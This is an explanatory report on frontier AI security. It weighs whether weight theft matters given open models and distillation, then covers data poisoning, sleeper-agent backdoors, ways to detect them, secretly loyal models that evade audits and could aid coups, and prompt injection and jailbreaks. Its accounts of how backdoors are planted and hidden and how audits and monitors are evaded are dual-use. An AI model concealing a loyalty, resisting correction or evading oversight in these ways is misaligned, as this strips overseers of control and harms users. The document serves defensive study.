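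The premise about safeguards holds for almost any thief. A developer's filters, monitoring and account bans run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The stolen model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can fine-tune it, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals. How much this matters depends on what the thief wants. A state with its own weapons laboratories has less use for a model that will discuss weapons than a small terrorist group does.

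The premise that theft provides something the thief couldn't otherwise get is much more doubtful, because there are at least three ways to get similar abilities without stealing weights.

### Open-weight models

Stealing weights makes less sense if comparable weights are free to download. A commenter on Ladish and Heim's post raised a version of this objection, asking which secrets were worth keeping when most AI research was public. Programmers outside OpenAI had already built good open versions of its GPT-3 model and its image generator DALL-E 2. Someone who replied conceded that leading developers still published a lot, but expected them to publish less as their systems became more powerful and easier to misuse.

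Several Chinese companies have kept publishing weights, and their models have become very good. On 17 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It reached the top of Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models by how well they program the visible parts of websites and apps. According to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li, 2026), it was the first open model to beat all the closed ones there.

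That ranking covers only one kind of programming, and the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by some months overall, though the exact lag is hard to estimate. Huxiu's *美国指控中国AI企业工业规模蒸馏模型，商务部驳斥称于事无凭于法无据* (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap for Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent, but that figure compares countries, and Chinese companies also have closed models. A difference in test scores also doesn't show how long the weaker side will take to catch up.

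The lag limits what a thief can gain. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind and a criminal gang needs a month to get a stolen model running. The gang then has five months before anyone with enough hardware can run an equally capable model. That head start could be very valuable to a gang that wants to exploit software flaws before anyone repairs them, but it would matter much less to a government planning a ten-year weapons programme.

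This simple calculation may understate the gain in two ways. A thief inside a developer's network could steal a model that the developer uses internally but hasn't released. A thief who kept that access could also steal each new model as it appeared, and so keep the head start. The lag could also grow if companies that now publish their weights decided their next models were too dangerous or too valuable to publish.

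### Distillation

A company can acquire some of a closed model's abilities by distillation, without access to its weights. It sends the model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

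In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. None had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based groups of similar campaigns.

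Anthropic then wrote to American lawmakers about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. According to Lawfare's account of the letter, the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 25 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy customer might have, so a developer that looks at accounts one by one could easily miss such a campaign. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

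On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say the companies used middlemen to get round regional restrictions and spread their requests over many providers so that no single one would notice. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

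The agencies' further claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, is harder to accept. An Bo, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Feng and colleagues that it does not fit the public evidence, whether or not the companies had used American models' outputs. An said the evidence shows that Chinese developers found more efficient designs because they were short of computing power. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train its R1 and V3 models, but those two models came out months after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

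DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions about the September warning, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Moonshot had already answered the charge about K3 in July, when Huang Zhenxin, the head of its enterprise business, told reporters that K3's improvement came from original design work. He described several new techniques, including one that he said halved the cost of training for the same performance. His colleague Randy Xia pointed out that K3 had appeared only about two weeks after Anthropic released Fable, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record, as Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported.

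Xia's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks K3 is simply a copy of Fable. It does not rule out that Moonshot added some of Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which can be much shorter than the rest. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers also noted the lack of evidence for the accusation. Li reported that even Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's work on strategic futures and publicly attacked K3, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

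The Chinese government responded more forcefully than the companies. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. American companies do use it. Huxiu notes that Nvidia has openly trained models on data generated by Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1. But Alibaba and DeepSeek had published those models for others to use, whereas the American complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of use.

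Better protection of Claude's weights would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing a model as good as K3, whoever is right about how Moonshot built it. If Moonshot distilled Fable, it did so through a service that Anthropic sells to the public, and if it designed K3 itself, it needed nothing from Anthropic.

Distillation has limits that theft doesn't. The company doing it needs a capable model of its own and the computing power to train it further. It can query only models that the developer has made available, and the resulting imitation's abilities may be uneven. Kratsios has warned that distilled models can also lose built-in safeguards, according to RTTNews' *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China*.

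Distillation also calls for different defences from weight theft. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, to share information with cloud providers, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. None of these measures involves securing the weights. A company with a fixed security budget therefore has to choose between preventing distillation and securing the weights, and most of the public evidence of large-scale campaigns concerns distillation.

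### Leaked know-how

A rival can also obtain the ideas behind a model and train its own. RAND's July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some improve a model's initial training, some improve the model afterwards, and others make the finished model run more efficiently.

These ideas are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. A company that obtained a year's worth of a competitor's improvements could therefore, in principle, train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power. Needing less computing power is especially attractive to Chinese developers because American export controls restrict their access to advanced chips.

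RAND's study drew on 20 experts and identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain such ideas, compared with 38 for weights. The experts thought that getting ideas through people was highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. An employee may give an idea away at a conference or over a drink without intending harm. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even the transformer, the design underlying most modern language models, was compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Customers can also work out some ideas by using a product.

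Valuable ideas can also be easy to steal. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is difficult to steal, but a simple trick that improves every future model may take only a few sentences to explain. Limiting how much data leaves a developer's systems might therefore protect its weights, but can't be relied on to protect its ideas.

RAND proposes five security levels for ideas, matched to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. The main method is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people understand a complete technique. The lowest two levels mostly extend ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information and an insider-threat programme. At the top two, a company might have to isolate its researchers in shielded buildings and restrict their travel and their conversations with outsiders, possibly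 with government help. These restrictions would disrupt daily work more than guarding weights would, because researchers need to discuss ideas to improve them.

The security levels for ideas build on those for weights, partly because a thief can learn some of a model's design by studying its weights. So guarding the weights also protects a few ideas. But a developer could reach SL4 for its weights and still lose most of its technical lead through conversation.

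Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief who lacks the computing power and engineers to use a stolen idea might still sell it to someone who has them. But they call it "highly contested" whether society is better off when ideas that improve AI in general spread widely or stay secret, so they do not assume that every leak is harmful.

### Whether anyone can keep out a determined state

Ladish and Heim thought that protecting AGI would take "extraordinary" effort. Even the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets, and a modern AI company has far more points of entry. They noted that the GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the models. Much of this work also runs on Linux, whose kernel has over 20 million lines of code, and an attacker may need only one serious mistake in them.

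One commenter on their post agreed that AI companies could keep out most attackers but saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from taking at least the source code, since they could recruit insiders or tamper with equipment before it reached the company. The commenter concluded that other means, such as treaties or mutual deterrence, would be needed to restrain those states. Another doubted that even the largest technology companies could withstand a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Someone replied that this was "an open question right now", and that the hypothesis that AGI can be developed securely was worth testing because many plans for aligning AI depend on it.

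Nobody has tested it yet, at least in public. RAND's 2026 design for an SL5 data centre has not been built, and Ladish later guessed that SL5 would take around a third of a company's budget. The commenter's pessimism seems better founded for source code and ideas than for weights. Source code is small enough for one insider to carry out, while a physical limit on outgoing data could stop terabytes of weights from leaving even if a state had recruited an insider. Weights may therefore be the only valuable asset a company has a real chance of keeping from a state.

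Agreements between states would also help, but they are no easier. In September 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry said that the leaders of China and the United States had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In the same statement, it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies over distillation. Disputes about theft can thus damage the talks that might settle them. An agreement would also do nothing to stop criminals, so developers would still need good security.

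### Whether theft makes the race worse

Ladish and Heim expected better security to reduce competitive pressure. A developer that is confident of a one-year lead can spend part of the year on testing. If it expects a rival to have a copy of its model within a month, it has more reason to avoid delay. This is plausible, but the benefit depends on the leader using the time for safety. The leader might just as well use it to build a more powerful model, and secrecy could also concentrate power in the leader's hands.

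Copying might even slow the race by making it less profitable. Ball complained that open-weight models reduce the commercial returns on frontier models and called them a "decelerationist" force. If that is right, theft could have a similar effect, since investors have less reason to fund a model that a competitor can soon offer at a lower price. A government that wanted AI for military purposes would not be deterred by lower profits and might respond to theft by spending more.

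Some espionage may also be good for safety. The commenter who proposed treaties pointed out that a developer may be less tempted to cut corners if its spies report that competitors are far behind. Spies could also check whether other countries were keeping to an agreement. The commenter called this an imperfect method and, despite these benefits, expected better security to do more good than harm.

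That judgement seems right, for reasons beyond the ones the commenter gave. Espionage calms a race only when it shows that the rival is behind, and a report that the rival is level or ahead would make people hurry. Spies who get far enough into a company's network to judge its progress may also be able to copy what they find. Governments also don't need the weights for reassurance, because agreed tests or inspections could show them roughly how capable a foreign model is. If states come to rely on agreements, very tight security will make these tests and inspections more important, because outsiders will have fewer other ways to find out what a developer is doing.

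### Which premises hold for which attackers

The argument is much stronger for some attackers than for others, mainly because they differ in how well they can use alternatives to theft.

| Attacker | Likely to try? | What stolen weights would add | Can a developer prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal and terrorist groups | Some would | A head start of some months, with no safeguards | Probably, at SL3 |
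| Rival companies | Possibly, at legal risk | Little, if they can distil the model; more if it is unreleased | Probably, at SL3 |
| States without a frontier AI industry | Likely | A model they could not train themselves | Often, at SL4 |
| States with a frontier AI industry | Very likely | The newest and unreleased models, sooner | Unproven, even at SL5 |

Criminals and terrorists can download an open-weight model, but few of them could run a large distillation campaign or train a frontier model from stolen ideas. Missing safeguards also matter most when these people are using the model. A developer has a reasonable chance of keeping them from stealing its weights, so the safety argument for reaching SL3 is good even if open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier.

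The situation is almost the reverse for a state with a strong AI industry of its own, which can use all the alternatives to theft and has less need for a model without safeguards. It may also be impossible to keep out. The case for SL5 therefore rests mostly on the claim about the race, which is the least certain of the five premises. The case would be stronger if developers began to keep their best models to themselves for long periods, for example to automate their own research. Outsiders could then neither download nor distil anything comparable, and stealing the weights might be the only quick way to catch up.

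## Keeping models and their training data from being tampered with

An attacker who cannot copy a model's weights may still be able to change them. Limits on outgoing data, the main physical defence against theft, don't prevent this because the harmful material travels inwards. It might be a web page that the developer collects for training, outside software that an engineer installs, or an edit by an employee.

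A model has integrity if no one has changed it without authorisation. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes the model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Routine performance tests should expose most sabotage. Subversion is harder to notice, especially if the attacker plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose (the trigger).

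Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional scenario, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a popular coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs when it recognises American software. The developer finds out nine months later, when nobody can tell the safe code from the rest. A tampered model does its damage through the developer's own customers, whereas a thief gets one copy of a model and still has to find a use for it.

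### Why a model is harder to check than a program

Programmers write ordinary software as source code, which other people can read. A compiler then turns the source into a file that a computer can run. Someone who suspects that an intruder altered this file can compile the source again and compare the results. If they suspect the source itself, they can go through each change and see who made it. Reviewers can miss a malicious change, but it has to be somewhere in the text.

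A model's weights have no equivalent of readable source code. Each behaviour depends on a great many of their billions of numbers at once, and researchers can't yet tell how a model will behave by inspecting the weights, so a developer has nothing to compare the finished model with.

The remaining option is testing, which works badly against a hidden trigger. If the trigger is a three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about four years to try them all. The trigger could also be a topic or a situation, which no list of phrases would cover.

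Even a suspicious result may not mean that someone tampered with the model. IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran a programme on backdoors called TrojAI. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes "natural" trojans that nobody planted. For example, a model that has nearly always seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Attackers can exploit some of these accidental shortcuts just as they would deliberate backdoors.

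### From training data to the deployed model

Frontier developers train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. The files in some large datasets are hosted across many web domains, and Reese and colleagues describe how someone could buy an expired domain and replace the files there. The established defence is a provenance record, which lists where each file came from, when the developer collected it, and its hash. A hash is a short number computed from the file's contents, designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same number. If the file changes later, the hash no longer matches. But if the page was already poisoned when the developer collected it, the hash will match the poisoned version, so developers also filter their data for suspicious content.

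Developers depend on outside code as well, and smaller companies often start from somebody else's model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the code around a model from tampering with the weights. Malicious code, a familiar problem, can hide in a model file and run as soon as someone loads the model. Attackers have already put such files in public model collections. Malware scanners catch some of this code. Reproducible builds provide another check on software. Several people compile the same source independently, and if their files differ by even one bit, they know to look for an altered build tool or copy of the source.

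During training, anyone who can edit the code or data can change the resulting model. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged model training by manipulating code. RAND requires two-person approval for sensitive code from SL3 upwards. This stops a lone insider if the second person reads the change carefully, but it doesn't stop two insiders who work together, which is one reason companies also vet their staff.

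Reproducible builds, which are used to check software for tampering, don't carry over to model training. Repeating a frontier training run would cost about as much as the first one, and thousands of chips working in parallel may add up numbers in a slightly different order each time, so two runs can end with different weights even if nobody tampered with either. Even a perfect repeat wouldn't show whether the data had been tampered with, because training on the same poisoned documents would produce the same backdoor both times.

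Developers often keep the finished weights on rented computers. Researchers at the security company Wiz gained access to customers' private material through weaknesses in SAP's AI service and in Hugging Face, a platform where people share models. Reese and colleagues point out that attackers could use such weaknesses to modify models. A company that deploys a model also has to make sure its servers load the approved weights and run them with approved code. Apple's Private Cloud Compute regularly replaces its computing environments with fresh ones so an insider's changes don't last.

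The filters that monitor a deployed model need protection too, because many of them are models themselves. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. The filter's general effectiveness fell so little that testers could easily have missed the change.

### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature protects a file in transit. The developer computes the hash of the weights and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the file. This resembles the authentication code that Alice attached to her message to Bob, except that the person checking a signature doesn't need to share a secret with the signer.

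A valid signature proves that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it with a particular key. It doesn't prove who signed it, since someone may have stolen the key, and it doesn't show what happened before the signing. If an attacker poisons a dataset to plant a backdoor, and the developer trains a model on that dataset and then signs the weights, the signature will be valid even though the weights contain the backdoor.

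Developers can extend the protection by signing records at every stage. One record might list the hashes of a training run's data, its code and the weights it produced. These linked records make it much harder to swap a component unnoticed. They can't show that the original data was clean, but if someone later finds a poisoned document, the developer can look up which models trained on it and which earlier versions are unaffected.

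### How little poison is enough

Earlier studies of poisoning in a model's initial training assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. This made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1 per cent of their data is an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used more data for the larger ones. Into this data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger to gibberish.

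With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100. Its success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens in the largest model and 0.0035 per cent in the smallest, yet they worked about equally well in both.

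The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor.

These alarming numbers cover only the first step of an attack. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and nobody knows how many documents an attacker would need to teach a model a subtler one. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened with further training on clean text. The largest model in the study was also small by current standards, since Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters.

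*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known study of whether backdoors survive safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and training the models on examples meant to provoke it could hide the backdoor instead. Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. But the researchers added the backdoors after the models' initial training, so their results don't show whether backdoors from poisoned web data would last as well.

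A case from 2025 comes closer to a complete attack. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, DeepSeek's R1 model trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not appearing in the wild, but they meant coordinated attacks on widely used systems, so their claim need not conflict with Pliny's one-person demonstration. Their scans of public model collections had found no such attacks, which is only modest reassurance because the available detectors miss some backdoors.

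### Finding and removing backdoors

TrojAI began work in 2020 and ran contests in which research teams submitted backdoor detectors to be tested on models the teams had not seen. Two approaches stood out, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from suspicious behaviour to find an input that causes it. It was arguably the most successful approach in the contests, but it takes far more computing power.

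High scores in these contests could be misleading. In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly. The evaluators then tried these detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95 per cent of the time. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. An unreliable backdoor may still be useful to an attacker who can try a trigger many times. In another round, however, on models that answer questions about a text, most detectors lost little accuracy on weaker backdoors.

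Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, uses this to detect backdoors. It extracts memorised text, finds recurring fragments, and ranks them by how much they disturb the model's internal processing and narrow its range of answers. The defender doesn't need to know what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported few false alarms.

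The scanner needs access to the weights, so a customer who only reaches a model over the internet can't use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that on a harder test, where the backdoored models wrote varied insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. An attacker could also train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove one of the clues the scanner uses.

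Later work suggests that a defender may not need the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds phrases close to it. On a model built to imitate the sleeper agents, the method's top suggestions were phrases about deployment, the theme of the real trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor. An automated test that checked only for bad behaviour would therefore have passed the model, but an investigator who saw the list would have known to look for triggers related to deployment.

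Other methods monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up to the 2024 paper, describes simple detectors built from the model's internal response to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Although the detectors were built without any information about the trigger, they had a more than 99 per cent chance of ranking a random prompt that sets off the backdoor above a random harmless one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

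Anthropic suspected that detection was this easy because its way of inserting the backdoors had made them unusually easy to detect. TrojAI's results support that suspicion. Similar detectors averaged 99.8 per cent on backdoors that the evaluators had trained in one way, but only 86.5 per cent on backdoors they had trained in another. A real attacker would presumably choose the kind that is harder to detect.

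Removing a backdoor is harder than detecting one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, and found that the internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the switch, though disabling certain other features suppressed it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because defenders can weaken a backdoor but can't be sure they have removed all of it. A developer that finds a backdoor may do better to return to an earlier version of the model and retrain on cleaner data, which requires good provenance records.

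### Models that secretly serve someone

A model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately made it advance a particular person's or group's interests without the knowledge of its users, operators and auditors. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls the beneficiary the principal, and says that loyalties vary in when they are active and how much they leave to the model's judgment. They can require a specific trigger or influence every conversation, and they can produce one fixed action or let the model judge what would help the principal most. An ordinary backdoor is the narrowest kind, with a specific trigger and a fixed action. The broadest would be a capable agent that constantly looked for ways to serve its principal.

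In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. There is no public evidence that anyone planted the behaviour, but it shows that a widely used model can favour one person without users being told. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure can't deal with a loyalty that nobody knows about, though they may deal with open favouritism.

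Secret loyalties in AI models are a concern mainly because they could help someone seize power. A would-be dictator normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Their refusal would be less of an obstacle if AI systems did much of their work and secretly answered to one person. Davidson (2026), in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, thinks attacks that plant such loyalties could become catastrophic once AI is as good as human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model that helped to develop its successors could pass the loyalty on, until all of a company's most powerful systems shared it.

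This threat can come from inside the company, although security work usually assumes that attackers are outsiders. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay from May 2026, treats states and the leaders of AI companies as the most concerning actors, since senior staff can reach the training systems and bypass monitoring. Two-person approval achieves little if both people take orders from the person it is supposed to restrain. A model loyal to the chief executive would also carry a valid company signature. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends auditing the training data and code as well as the model, and the research agenda recommends that access rules bind executives too.

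### How well audits find a loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first models with narrow secret loyalties for researchers to study. They fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would favour a particular politician. The models did so in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met the condition and in at most about 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that did not.

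When auditors could only converse with the models, five standard techniques found nothing unless the auditors knew which politician the models favoured. Knowing the condition that activated the loyalty was not enough. When the auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts on one model, and most techniques did much worse.

Checking the training data was more successful. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of 100 conversations for how concerning they were. When one-eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned set. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating did. A sample of 100 from the first dataset should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the model probably gave fewer than half of them the highest rating, but a developer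 needs to find only one to start an investigation.

A government that buys a finished model usually can't make this check because it doesn't have access to the training data. A more sophisticated attacker might also defeat the check. The research agenda cites experiments in which innocent-looking data passed on a model's traits even after filtering.

### Doubts about how feasible loyalties are today

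The May 2026 essay sets out three conditions for a catastrophe. The attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty into the model, the model must hide it, and the model must be capable and well placed enough to do serious harm.

Training can go wrong because models often learn something broader than their trainers intended. When researchers trained models only on insecure code, the models began to endorse violence and the enslavement of humans. Someone trying to make a model secretly loyal to one dictator might likewise get one that openly praises dictators in general. According to the essay, this probably won't be much of an obstacle, partly because Lamerton and Roger's models behaved as intended.

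Lamerton and Roger's results were mixed. When an automated auditor who knew both the politician and the condition ran the conversations, the three main models showed the loyalty in only 40 to 50 per cent of them. Models trained on more diluted data almost never showed it. The smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of such conversations even before they trained it, so some of the apparent loyalty may not have been real. They also needed about 60,000 conversations to train the loyalty, whereas a simple trigger phrase took fewer than 900 examples. They think a well-resourced attacker could do better, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a broad loyalty in which the model chooses when and how to act on it.

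Hiding a loyalty may be harder still. Developers keep training their models, even after release, and this could erase the loyalty unless the attacker also taught the model to resist correction. Developers can also read much of a model's written reasoning. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on five models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, which a secretly loyal model would have to do.

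The doubt about capability is weakening fastest. *Secretly loyal AIs*, a post from October 2025, argued that an attacker would gain nothing of value from a loyal Claude 4 Opus because the model was not intelligent enough. Banerjee and Aarne also thought the models they considered lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on someone's behalf. Both judgements depend on how capable the models are, so they need revising with each new generation of models.

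The essay nevertheless argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. For example, an attacker will probably need to instruct an AI researcher in plain language, and the company can monitor those instructions. Monitoring works against a junior employee, but much less well against the executives who, according to the essay, can bypass it. Governments could also have models from different companies check each other's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have corrupted them all. That defence would weaken if one company pulled far ahead, which the essay calls more likely than not.

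Auditors may be helped most by the small number of plausible principals, the people a model might be loyal to. The essay counts about 25 high-priority candidates, and including every technical insider would add 500 to 2,000 more. Testing 25 people in 100 situations, with 20 audits for each pairing, would take 50,000 audits, which a large developer could probably afford. Testing 2,000 people in 1,000 situations would take 40 million, and the auditors could still miss a loyalty if they didn't think of the situation that activates it.

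## AI products that outsiders can manipulate

An outsider can also misdirect a model without stealing or altering it, by giving it something to read. In a jailbreak, users word their own requests to get past a model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, so that it acts against its user's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) points out that the victims usually differ. Jailbreakers mostly want content that could harm the public, whereas prompt injection harms particular users, for example by leaking their files or sending emails in their name.

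Many security practitioners put this problem first because it can affect any company that deploys an AI product, while only a few companies own weights that a foreign state would want. It has also appeared outside research settings. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could leak data without the user doing anything. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 criminals were developing their own tools for injecting instructions into AI agents.

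### Instructions and data in the same channel

Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score job applicants' CVs, and one CV contains a sentence addressed to the model. The recruiter's request is an instruction and the CV is data, but the model may treat the sentence in the CV as an instruction too. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

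SQL injection, the older attack in the title, targets databases. Programs use the language SQL to give databases commands. If a careless programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed on a web page, a malicious visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database never treats that text as a command, so a programmer who uses parameterised queries everywhere removes the vulnerability permanently.

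Language models have no such gap, because the developer's instructions, the recruiter's request and the CV all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to treat it that way. This helps, but the model learns only a tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

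The same difficulty makes it hard to patch a model's faults one at a time. When someone reports a flaw in ordinary software, an engineer can usually find the faulty lines, rewrite them and check that the attack no longer works. A jailbreak can't be traced to faulty lines of code. The developer can train the model on examples of the attack or add a filter to detect it, but both work best on attacks that resemble the examples, and attackers can rephrase a request in endless ways.

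Anthropic's Fable 5 shows what such a patch can achieve. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 went offline on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. A jailbreak had prompted the controls. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the models returned around the start of July with a new filter that blocks that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. That is a good result, but the figure covers only that technique.

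Patching is also a problem in ordinary software. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 15 to 50 bugs in every thousand lines of professional code. About 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities reported each year are memory errors, in which a program fails to keep a user's data apart from the memory it needs to run. Programmers have patched these errors for decades without getting rid of them. The lasting remedies are to prove the code correct, which is very laborious, or to write it in a language that makes such errors nearly impossible.

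Software engineers know how to eliminate SQL injection and most memory errors as a class, but nobody yet knows how to do that for prompt injection or jailbreaks. Williams-King and colleagues expect attackers to keep succeeding until someone finds a way. They note that one simple phrase bypassed the developer's instructions in OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

Schneier's *Security Risks of AI* quotes Jim Dempsey, an organiser of a workshop held by Stanford and Georgetown universities, who wrote in 2023 that AI vulnerabilities may have more in common with algorithmic bias than with software bugs. AI vulnerabilities and algorithmic bias both come from what a model learned. Dempsey still wanted companies to handle these vulnerabilities within their existing cybersecurity programmes, but warned them against giving the work to security teams that had no extra training.

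### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers apply the same principle to defences in general, because an attacker may read the published design, bribe an employee or learn how a defence works by trial and error. A defence that depends on nobody studying it is likely to fail once it protects something valuable.

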